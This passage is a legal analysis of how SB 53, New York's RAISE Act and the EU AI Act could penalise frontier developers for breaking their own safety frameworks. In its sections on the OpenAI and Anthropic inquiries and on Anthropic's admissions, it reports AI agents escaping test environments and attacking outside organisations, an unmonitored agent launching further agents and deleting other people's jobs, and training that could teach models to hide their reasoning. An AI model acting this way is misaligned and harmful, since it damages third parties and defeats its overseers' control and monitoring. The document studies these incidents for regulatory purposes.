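The first power does not extend to Article 55, so Article 93 gives the Commission no express power to tell a provider to run the evaluation that Article 55 required. The Commission could request mitigation only after an evaluation of its own had raised serious concern. In principle it could restrict or withdraw the model without that evaluation, because the third power requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", but it would struggle to justify this for one late test.

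A case could also end by agreement. If, during a structured dialogue with the AI Office, a provider offers to take mitigation measures, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. For example, a developer that released a model without a promised safeguard might offer to add it by a fixed date. If the developer broke that commitment, the Commission could reopen any proceedings it had closed.

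The implementing regulation allows the Commission to take interim measures before formal proceedings begin, including keeping a model off the market. It can do so only if evidence appears to show an infringement and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

### Fines

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a provider for infringing the Act, failing to answer a request for information properly, ignoring a requested measure, or refusing access to a model. In all four cases, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million.

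The maximum fine depends on the developer's turnover, so the number of missed tests matters much less than it does under SB 53. Skipping six evaluations does not by itself multiply the maximum by six, though the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the infringement when it sets the fine.

All four also require intention or negligence, but the Act defines neither term. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a case about data protection fines, the Court of Justice held that a regulator can fine a company that could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it realised this. The regulator did not have to show that the company's management knew about the conduct.

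If the Court took the same approach to the AI Act, ignorance of the law would rarely protect a large developer. The wording of an admission could considerably help the Commission show intention or negligence. "We knew the evaluation was overdue and released the model anyway" suggests intention, while "we miscounted the days" suggests negligence at most. But the Commission would still have to show that the release or the miscount led to a breach of Article 55, since carelessness about a company's own Framework is not enough to infringe the Act.

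Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond in writing. The provider can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, starting from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct is continuing, the day it ends. Each request for information restarts the five years, up to a normal maximum of ten. California's Attorney General may have only one year under SB 53, so an admission of an old deviation could come too late for California but still in time for the Commission.

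Deviations between August 2025 and August 2026, before the Commission could impose fines, are harder to assess. The Commission promised in its *General FAQ* on the guidelines to treat signatories that had not fully implemented the Code during that year as acting in good faith, and to enforce all the duties from 2 August 2026. A provider could also argue that a fine for conduct that ended before that date would be retroactive punishment, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights restricts. This argument would not help a provider that was still in breach on 2 August.

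### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first serious test of these powers concerns AI agents that left their test environments in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 31 July, two days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, its officials told reporters they were in talks with both companies, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

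The first formal requests for information followed, covering cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported on 9 September that Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, had confirmed them but had not named the recipients.

By mid-October the inquiry had reached OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relays a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent requests for information. Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the Commission had asked leading developers in its requests whether, among other things, they run models in environments the models cannot escape.

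Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, although the decision might slip to January (recounted in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. As of 6 December, it had not announced proceedings or fined either company over these incidents.

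The Commission can open proceedings before it has found an infringement. Under the implementing regulation, it opens them to consider a fine and must close them if it finds no grounds for one. Opening proceedings also carries a political risk. The Next Web reported that President Trump had threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law.

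Both companies have signed the Code, so their Frameworks could become evidence. But the reported questions are about containment, outside evaluation and monitoring, and the people who spoke to Bloomberg described a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could bring that case under Article 55 whether or not either company had departed from its Framework.

### Does the research exemption cover these tests?

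The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act did not apply to the tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on AI models before they reach the market. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release from the definition of a general-purpose AI model. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from a professional association for privacy specialists, treats such models as outside the Act on both grounds.

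The scope of the exemption matters for deviations in general, because developers carry out many of the steps in their frameworks before release. If the exemption covers everything that happens before a model reaches the market, a developer could skip a promised test on an experimental model without infringing the Act, as long as it never released the model.

There are good arguments against reading it so broadly. Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks that stem from a model's "development". Under the Commission's guidelines, as PPC Land quotes them, a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run", long before release. The law firm Freshfields explains that providers must assess risks and maintain cybersecurity throughout that lifecycle.

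The two sets of provisions fit together reasonably well if the developer eventually releases the model. The developer then has to answer for how it assessed the model's risks during development, including any test it skipped. The provisions are much harder to reconcile if the developer never releases the model. The guidelines do not settle the question, because they are not binding and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

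The exemption also applies only before a model is on the market, so it would not cover new tests on a version of Claude that customers were already using. The Commission considers that a company can place a model on the market just by using it internally, if that use is essential to providing a product or service to others. An unreleased model that wrote much of the code for a company's commercial products might therefore count as being on the market.

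Finally, Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic set out to test its agents on outside organisations, but the agents attacked real systems. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported in September that it was unclear how the provision applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test, and that the incidents had led lawmakers and legal experts to ask whether the EU should amend the Act. If the Commission opens proceedings, it will have to decide how the provision applies before it can fine either company for the escapes themselves. It could fine a company for misleading answers about the escapes without deciding this, provided that its requests for information were valid.

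## Which document is binding, and who decides what it required?

California can penalise a developer only for departing from the document that serves as its frontier AI framework, which may not be the company's best-known safety policy. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish one document to comply with the law and another that they describe as going beyond it. A company that admits departing from the more ambitious document may still have complied with its frontier AI framework. If the state and the developer disagree about what the framework required, a court decides.

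### The documents Anthropic and OpenAI have named

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is separate from its SB 53 framework. Shortly before the Act took effect, Anthropic published the *Frontier Compliance Framework* as its framework "for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements". Anthropic said the older policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy" and might go further than the law or differ from it. The April 2026 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* still begins by describing it as "our voluntary framework". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about that year's rewrite, the company lists the *Frontier Compliance Framework* among the public documents through which it meets the requirements of California, New York and the EU.

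Anthropic's compliance framework and its voluntary policy probably overlap, because Anthropic describes much of the framework as an evolution of practices it has followed for years. But Anthropic can change one without changing the other. It issued four versions of the voluntary policy between February and May 2026, according to its update log (Anthropic, 2026).

OpenAI made a similar split on 28 May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is the company's frontier AI framework for California and the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework for the EU. OpenAI (2026) says its older *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the newer document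 uses California's figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion.

OpenAI publishes only a summary of its EU Framework, so outsiders cannot always tell whether an admitted lapse deviated from the full version.

SB 53 had been in force for almost five months when OpenAI published the new document. For conduct during those months, California would have to establish which document was OpenAI's framework, and the *Preparedness Framework* is the obvious candidate. If OpenAI denied that, it would have to point to another published document that covered the ten topics. If it had none, it would have broken the duty to publish a framework.

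### Google, Meta and xAI

When SB 53 became law, the best-known safety documents of the other three developers were Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and the *Risk Management Framework* of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The titles alone do not show which document each company uses to comply with SB 53. Meta's title matches the statutory term, but Meta chose it in February 2025, months before Governor Newsom signed the Act. Anthropic and OpenAI had well-known safety frameworks before they named different documents for California. If Google, Meta or xAI admitted a lapse, the first question would again be which document the company had designated on the date of the lapse.

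Google has signed the EU Code of Practice, and xAI has signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter, so both must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Framework. Meta has not signed, so the Code does not require it to submit one.

### When a breach of the voluntary document matters

If Anthropic announced that it had published a risk report required by its *Responsible Scaling Policy* a month late, it would be admitting a departure from that voluntary policy. To seek a penalty for breach of Anthropic's *Frontier Compliance Framework*, California would normally have to show that the framework contained the same deadline.

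The simplest way to show this is to find the same step in both documents, but a developer may repeat only part of it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The highest cyber tier in the *Frontier Governance Framework* uses almost the same words. In the older *Preparedness Framework*, however, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The newer document omits that promise. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and adds that a model with acceptable risk "may be approved for continued development". This might imply, but does not state, that OpenAI will stop developing a model with unacceptable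 risk.

The difference mattered after the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the OpenAI model involved seemed to have met the Critical criteria. The founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, agreed on "a plain reading". Both were reading the *Preparedness Framework*, but OpenAI had by then named the other document for California.

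The state might instead cite OpenAI's statement in the newer document that it runs models in a sandbox "with restricted egress by default", which limits their outgoing network connections. OpenAI could answer that it had such a sandbox and the agents escaped from it.

One document can also adopt the terms of another by referring to it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that it and the *Preparedness Framework* "together describe OpenAI's practices", and directs readers to an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* for "additional detail" on how OpenAI governs deployment. In *Shaw v. Regents of the University of California* (1997), a contract case, a California appeal court required a reference to be "clear and unequivocal" before it would treat another document's terms as part of a contract. Directing readers to more detail probably doesn't meet that standard. The reference to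 the appendix comes closer than the general statement, but even if it did meet the standard, it would bring in only the appendix.

California could also argue that the voluntary policy is itself a frontier AI framework. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and Anthropic's policy fits that description well. However, the Act requires each developer to publish "a" framework covering ten topics, and Anthropic has designated a different document as its framework. A court might also hesitate to penalise a company for promising more than the law required, since the company could respond by withdrawing the extra promises. The argument is therefore weaker than showing that the designated document required the step.

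A voluntary policy can still create liability, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk in any document. If a company publicly claimed that it always paused development at a certain threshold, knowing that it did not, the state could rely on that prohibition or on the Unfair Competition Law.

### Which commitments can a developer break?

A developer can clearly break a promise to do a named thing by a date. It cannot break a statement that it "may" do something by choosing not to do it. Many commitments fall in between, because they depend on a judgement that the developer reserves for itself. OpenAI's two documents contain examples of each:

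| OpenAI's wording | Where it appears | Can OpenAI break it? |
|---|---|---|
| It will assess the framework "at least once every 12 months" | *Frontier Governance Framework* | Yes, by missing the deadline |
| It will publish the reasons for material changes "within 30 days of the update" | *Frontier Governance Framework* | Yes, by missing the deadline |
| "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts" | *Frontier Governance Framework* | No |
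| It "implements appropriate safety mitigations" | *Frontier Governance Framework* | Only if the state shows that the mitigations were not appropriate |
| It will "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards | *Preparedness Framework* | Yes, once a model reaches that level |

Even a firm deadline can be unclear. OpenAI counts its 12 months from the "Effective Dates" of SB 53 and the EU Code. SB 53's effective date is clear, but the Code's might be July 2025, when it was published, or that August, when the AI Act's duties began. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished evaluations three days after a three-month interval ended, and called its own definition of the interval ambiguous.

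In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises to determine every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models. It lists cases where it will consider an update unnecessary, such as when it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. OpenAI would break this commitment if it failed to make the determination, but not merely because six months passed without a new report.

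Some exceptions depend on what competitors do. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI can lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Lowering the safeguards is therefore not necessarily a deviation, but doing so without telling the public would be. Anthropic's 2026 policy also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

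Developers have a reasonable argument for flexible wording. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, concludes on balance that honesty about a company's constraints is better than commitments it won't follow. Tests also change quickly, and a company that promised to run a particular test for years might end up running an obsolete one. But a framework made up almost entirely of "may" and "where appropriate" would give the public very little to rely on. It might also fail to satisfy the duty to describe the developer's approach to each of the ten topics, especially in New York. The state could then penalise the developer for publishing an inadequate framework, although it couldn't show that the developer had broken it.

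### The allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation of an SB 53 violation depended on one line in a table. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and treated it as its first model with High cybersecurity capability, the level below Critical. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was this capable but could not rule it out. The model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests. In one, it completed 80% of a set of simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex.

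OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires, among other things, that a model at this level in "large-scale internal deployment" have safeguards against misalignment that meet the company's High standard. These safeguards protect against a model that acts against its developer's wishes, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself outside the company. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI released the model without them.

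OpenAI replied that the model did not need the safeguards. It wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every High cyber model needed them for internal deployment. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated this ability in proxy evaluations and that internal experts had confirmed this. OpenAI disputed what the clause meant but, in the replies Nolan reported, did not deny that the *Preparedness Framework* was the relevant document.

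**The case for OpenAI's reading.** The words "in conjunction with" appear in the *Preparedness Framework*, in the column next to the safeguard requirements, where OpenAI explains that a High cyber model with long-range autonomy might escape the company's controls. The requirements column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so it is reasonable to read each safeguard as a response to the risk beside it. If that risk arises only when a model is autonomous, a model without autonomy may not need the safeguard. The word "guidelines" also suggests some flexibility, although the items below it begin with "require".

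There are three arguments against OpenAI's reading. First, the requirement mentions only large-scale internal deployment, not autonomy. Second, the line about cybersecurity would add little on this reading, because a separate table in the *Preparedness Framework* already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has both long-range autonomy and High capability in any tracked category. Third, the framework lists a lack of autonomy among the claims OpenAI can use to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI should demonstrate the lack of autonomy as part of the safeguards assessment, rather than treat it as a reason to skip the assessment.

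At least one outside reader understood the clause that way before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the AI Lab Watch blog, said that High cyber capability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. Calvin was more certain, writing after the release that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

The critics have the better reading of the text, but OpenAI's is plausible enough that a court would have to consider it seriously.

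Even on OpenAI's reading, the state could dispute whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust evaluations for it and relied on substitutes. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tested the model, observed it making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. But the security firm Irregular found that the model could not solve any of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the absence of autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

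OpenAI also treated uncertainty about the two abilities differently. It assumed High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, but it had no evidence of long-range autonomy and so did not assume it.

If the requirement applied, the system card would be valuable evidence for the state. In it, OpenAI disclosed that it monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and that this monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. The state would still need to prove that the internal deployment was "large-scale", a term the framework does not define, and that no other safeguard met the standard.

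California's Attorney General declined to confirm or deny an investigation, and there has been no public finding against OpenAI over the release. OpenAI promised to clarify the clause in a later version, and by August it was preparing one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### How would a court read a self-written rule?

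SB 53 does not specify how to interpret a framework, or give the developer's interpretation any special weight. A court would probably start with the ordinary meaning of the words and their context, as it does with contracts and statutes. OpenAI's undisclosed intention would count for little by itself, because California courts generally interpret a contract by what its words and the surrounding circumstances conveyed.

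Evidence from before the dispute would be much more useful. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to document the decisions and reasoning of its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that reviews test results and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's explanation would be more credible if those records showed that the group had always treated autonomy as a condition, and much less credible if they showed that staff noticed the missing safeguards shortly before the release and then looked for another reading.

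If the meaning was still unclear, a court would have to decide which side the uncertainty should count against. Under section 1654 of California's Civil Code, courts should interpret uncertain contract wording "most strongly against the party who caused the uncertainty to exist", but only after other methods have failed. The reason for this rule applies well to a safety framework, since the developer chose every word and could have been clearer, while the public had no chance to negotiate. The developer would also struggle to argue that it had no warning of a rule it wrote.

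Consumer protection law takes a similar approach. Under the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy on deception, a seller whose claim has two reasonable meanings, one of them false, is liable for the false one. This rule would help California most if the state accused a developer of making a misleading statement about its safeguards. It would help less if the state accused the developer of failing to comply with its framework, because compliance depends on what the framework required, not on what readers might have believed.

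The developer would argue that a framework is not a contract and that courts should interpret penalties narrowly. Courts often resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. In *People ex rel. Lungren v. Superior Court* (1996), a case about lead in taps, the California Supreme Court observed that the state's courts had generally not extended this principle to statutes with only civil penalties, and it interpreted the law broadly to protect the public. SB 53 has only civil penalties and instructs courts to construe it liberally, so the developer's argument is weaker than it would be in a criminal case. The argument still has some chance because *Lungren* concerned unclear legislation rather than an unclear document written by the company itself.

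A court would most likely count ambiguity against the developer only if both readings remain reasonable after it has considered the text and the earlier evidence. It could then order a smaller penalty for an understandable mistake, since SB 53 ties the amount to the severity of the violation.

This rule would not help the state with discretionary wording. "We may consult outside experts" is clear, so a court could not turn it into a duty by reading it against its author. Developers who feared the rule could protect themselves by making their promises more precise or by replacing them with options.

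Commitments that depend on the developer's own judgement are harder to classify. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, and company leaders can approve or reject the group's recommendations on safeguards. If a framework promises only that a committee will decide, the developer complies once the committee has decided, even if outsiders think the decision was wrong. California contract law requires a party with this kind of discretion to use it in good faith, and a court might borrow that principle. The state could then challenge a decision the committee made without looking at the test results, but not one it reached honestly on mixed evidence.

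## What have developers admitted so far?

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of falling short of its own safety promises. In 2024 it conceded that it had missed a testing deadline and other requirements in its safety framework, but no law then required it to follow the framework. In August 2026 it disclosed a much more serious lapse. For about 11 months, filters meant to stop its models helping with biological weapons did not run on conversations with its contractors. SB 53 was in force for roughly a third of that period, but California could penalise the lapse as a breach only if Anthropic had promised those filters in its *Frontier Compliance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the law.

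### Anthropic's late tests in 2024

On 15 October 2024, the day the second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect, Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy. Anthropic wrote that it had found a few instances where it "fell short of meeting the full letter of its requirements":

- It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended.
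- It replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy specified for testing a model's autonomy, without updating the policy, which on one reading it also had to do.
- Some evaluations left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- It had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the policy's safety buffer, which was supposed to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in computing power short of a dangerous capability.

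Anthropic conceded that it had not fully met its own requirements, though it did not use the word "violation". It said that the three-day delay had allowed better tests and that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. The new policy extended the interval to six months.

The late test is the easiest of the four to prove, because the only evidence needed is the deadline and the completion date. If a test were late today under a frontier AI framework, Anthropic's defence would probably reduce the penalty but not excuse the breach, since SB 53 does not require harm for a violation. But the admission came more than a year before SB 53 took effect and almost ten months before the EU's duties began.

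### Eleven months without biological-weapons classifiers

In May 2025 Anthropic released its first models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The classifiers are separate AI systems that check conversations for dangerous content. Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, that until April 2026 the classifiers had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers.

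*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic conceded that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable attackers it plans for. It added in a footnote that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

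The cause was a flag meant only for internal use, which switched off blocking on these platforms. It also switched off logging, so nobody could find the problem later without going back to the raw transcripts.

Anthropic then had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything the contractors had typed. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. The remaining 62 came from neither source. This is fairly good evidence that the lapse did little damage, though its strength depends on how well the model detected dangerous requests.

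In a new report in August 2026, Anthropic also changed its February rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", according to thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The classifiers were still off when Anthropic published the February rating. Its rating for misalignment also rose from "very low" to "low", but that was a new assessment of current models.

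The same report discloses a separate incident. In April 2026, a few contractors found a way to get an API key that gave them unrestricted conversations with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was not on general release. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low.

### Which promise covered the contractors?

The promise closest to the lapse is in Anthropic's plan for meeting its ASL-3 standard, a set of stronger protections for models that might help someone with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic states in the plan that it uses real-time classifiers to block dangerous uses. It exempts some users, but only after a manual review of matters including their organisation's legitimacy and their information security. A misapplied flag exempted the contractors, and their vendors did the vetting. Anthropic might reply that the vendors were the organisations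 it needed to vet, but it has conceded that many vendors had inadequate screening.

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* is less useful to a regulator, even apart from being voluntary. In the version in force when the lapse began, Anthropic promised to act promptly to reduce the risk if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that the company could not implement immediately. That promise fits a company that knows its safeguards are missing, and neither Constantin nor thezvi reports that Anthropic knew.

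Version 3.4 of the policy was in force by the time of the August disclosure. In it, Anthropic promises either to keep its practices in line with its risk reports or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", so it keeps the promise if it deviates and then reports the deviation.

For SB 53, the promise would have to be in the *Frontier Compliance Framework*. Anthropic says that document describes its approach to reducing several risks, including chemical and biological threats. The state would have to show that the approach included the classifiers and that the promise covered contractors.

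The contractors' involvement could weaken the state's case. SB 53's definition of "deploy" excludes giving a third party access to a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, which describes most human feedback work. If Anthropic promised classifiers only on "deployed" models, and its framework uses the word as the Act does, it could argue that the promise didn't cover these contractors. However, SB 53 also requires a framework to address risks from internal use, and Anthropic would struggle to argue that contractors on its own platforms were neither outside users nor part of its internal use.

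Neither Constantin nor thezvi quotes Anthropic as calling the lapse a breach of any framework. This doesn't settle what the company concluded privately. Under version 3.4, Anthropic investigates and documents staff reports of possible noncompliance with the voluntary policy. Even if a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, the company says only that it "may" tell the public.

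### How much of the lapse falls under each law?

The classifiers were off until some point in April 2026, so between 90 and 120 days of the lapse fall under SB 53. If traffic was even, those days would account for about 40 million of the 133 million exchanges. The lapse before the Act took effect cannot violate SB 53, though a court might consider a breach more severe if it began long before then.

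If California's one-year limit for penalties applies, the Attorney General would have until April 2027 to sue over the last days of the lapse. The deadline for the first days would be January 2027, unless the state could show that the violation was continuing or that the year began only when Anthropic disclosed the lapse.

The February report might be a separate violation, and it falls entirely within the period SB 53 covers. Anthropic says in the introduction that it evaluates how far its systems "pose catastrophic risk", and SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Anthropic could respond that it uses the term in its ordinary sense, as in the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and not as SB 53 defines it. But a biological weapon that killed more than 50 people could fall under both meanings.

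Anthropic's better defence is that it made the statement in good faith, since the flag that disabled the classifiers also disabled the logs that might have revealed the problem. But SB 53 also requires the statement to have been reasonable under the circumstances. The state could ask why Anthropic rated the risk as very low without checking that its main safeguard was running for 50,000 people. The state would also have to show that the difference between "very low" and "low" was material.

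In the EU, the duties in Article 55 applied from August 2025 to newly released models, such as Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic has until August 2027 to bring the models it released in May 2025 into compliance. The lapse ended about four months before the Commission could impose fines, so Anthropic could argue that a fine would be retroactive. Anthropic could also invoke the research exemption for conversations with unreleased models. Even without a fine, the Commission could use its power to request information about which models the contractors used and when.

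New York's RAISE Act does not apply, because the lapse ended before 2027.

### Mistakes in training and testing

Developers also admit mistakes that may not involve any step they promised to take. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for signs of deception. If training rewards or penalises the reasoning itself, a model may learn to hide what it is doing.

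Anthropic admitted in its August report that it had accidentally exposed its models to this risk. According to thezvi, the company found that during several training runs, the models' written reasoning had been visible to the systems that calculate rewards. Anthropic estimated that this affected 0.2% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and 5.1% for Claude Mythos Preview. It had previously believed it had removed almost all such leaks.

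A regulator could treat these leaks as a breach only if Anthropic had promised in its frontier AI framework to keep written reasoning out of the reward calculation. A general promise to monitor models for deception would probably not be enough, because Anthropic would still have done the monitoring, even if the leaks made it less reliable.

Anthropic disclosed other failures in the same part of its report. In one training run, a bug taught an early version of a model to engage in bad behaviour as well as report it, so Anthropic restarted training from before the error. In another case, an employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task. The agent started other unmonitored agents on a computing cluster with access to very sensitive resources. Anthropic noticed only after an agent had deleted other people's jobs.

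The incident with the unmonitored agents is more likely than the training bug to involve a framework step. A developer might promise in its framework to monitor all the agents it uses internally, and a gap in monitoring would then be a deviation. A developer is less likely to promise that its training data will contain no errors.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, describes attacks on three organisations by Claude models under test, which raise a similar question. Anthropic had deliberately turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, but the models had internet access because another company's test environment was misconfigured. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to "a failure of operational security". This is an admission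 of poor security, which breaches SB 53 only if Anthropic's framework promised the specific protection that failed.

The timing of the tests is also unclear. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which period, models and types of evaluation its review of 141,006 test runs covered. If an incident happened before January 2026, SB 53 could not apply to it.

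*The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (Newton, 2026) reports that OpenAI has made comparable disclosures about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, in more detail than the law required. In the earlier dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI admitted that its monitoring of internal use had limits but denied that its framework required more.

### Late reports

Outsiders can tell that a safety report was late without the developer admitting it, because the release and publication dates are usually both public. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of the model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. It told the news site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental". In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, its name for a similar document, saying the model was not "frontier". xAI promised in February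 2025 to revise its draft safety framework within three months but took until August.

Under SB 53, a late model report can be a violation even if the developer's framework sets no deadline. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) explains that a large frontier developer must post its report by the time it makes a new frontier model available to third parties. Calling a public release "experimental" would probably not excuse a delay, unless the developer could show that it had released the model mainly to develop or evaluate it. A company also could not avoid the duty by deciding that a model was not "frontier", because the Act defines the term by the computing power used in training.

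Version 3.4 of Anthropic's voluntary policy requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report must cover events up to a date no more than 30 days before publication. The August report covered events up to 15 July and was published on the last day the 30-day limit allowed.

Other deadlines are much harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic also promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, but only Anthropic knows when the 30 days start.

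### Which admissions could lead to a penalty?

The table sorts these cases by what the developer conceded. "Possibly" means that the dates allow a case, not that the evidence is sufficient.

| Kind | Case | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of a framework step conceded | Anthropic's late tests and other shortfalls, 2024 | No, too early | No, too early | No, too early |
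| Safety failure conceded, but not a breach | Anthropic's missing classifiers, May 2025 to April 2026 | Possibly, from 1 January 2026 | No, ended before 2027 | Possibly for newer models, but a fine could be retroactive |
| Safety failure conceded, but not a breach | Anthropic's February 2026 risk rating | Possibly, as a misleading statement | No, too early | Not by itself |
| Safety failure conceded, but not a breach | Anthropic's exposed reasoning, disclosed August 2026 | Only for training in 2026, and only if its framework promised to prevent this | No, unless it recurs in 2027 | Only if it led to inadequate risk assessment or mitigation |
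| Safety failure conceded, but not a breach | Anthropic's unmonitored agents, disclosed August 2026 | Only if it happened in 2026 and its framework promised to monitor them | No, unless the gap in monitoring continues into 2027 | Only if it led to inadequate risk assessment or mitigation |
| Safety failure conceded, but not a breach | Anthropic's three test incidents, disclosed July 2026 | Possibly, for any that happened in 2026 | No, too early | Possibly, subject to the research exemption |
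| Late publication | Google's model card and xAI's revised framework, 2025 | No, too early | No, too early | No, neither missed a deadline under the Act |

GPT-4.1 does not fit the table because OpenAI denied that it owed a separate report at all.

New York could still act on a failure that continues into 2027. In its August report, Anthropic conceded that its monitoring did not yet cover all employees, or all use of computing clusters with very sensitive resources. If its framework commits it to full coverage on 1 January and the gap remains, the RAISE Act would apply from that day.

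## Does a public admission prove the violation?

A public admission is good evidence of the facts it states, and in a simple case those facts may be most of what a state Attorney General needs. The state must still prove what the framework required, and a court does not have to accept the developer's opinion on whether it broke the law. In the EU, a provider's admission that it ran a test late does not by itself establish that it breached Article 55 of the AI Act.

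### Why a court can consider the admission

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that one side offers as proof that it is true. Courts normally exclude hearsay, partly because nobody can cross-examine the person who made the statement. If California's Attorney General offered a developer's system card to prove that a test was late, it would be hearsay, so the state would need an exception to use it.

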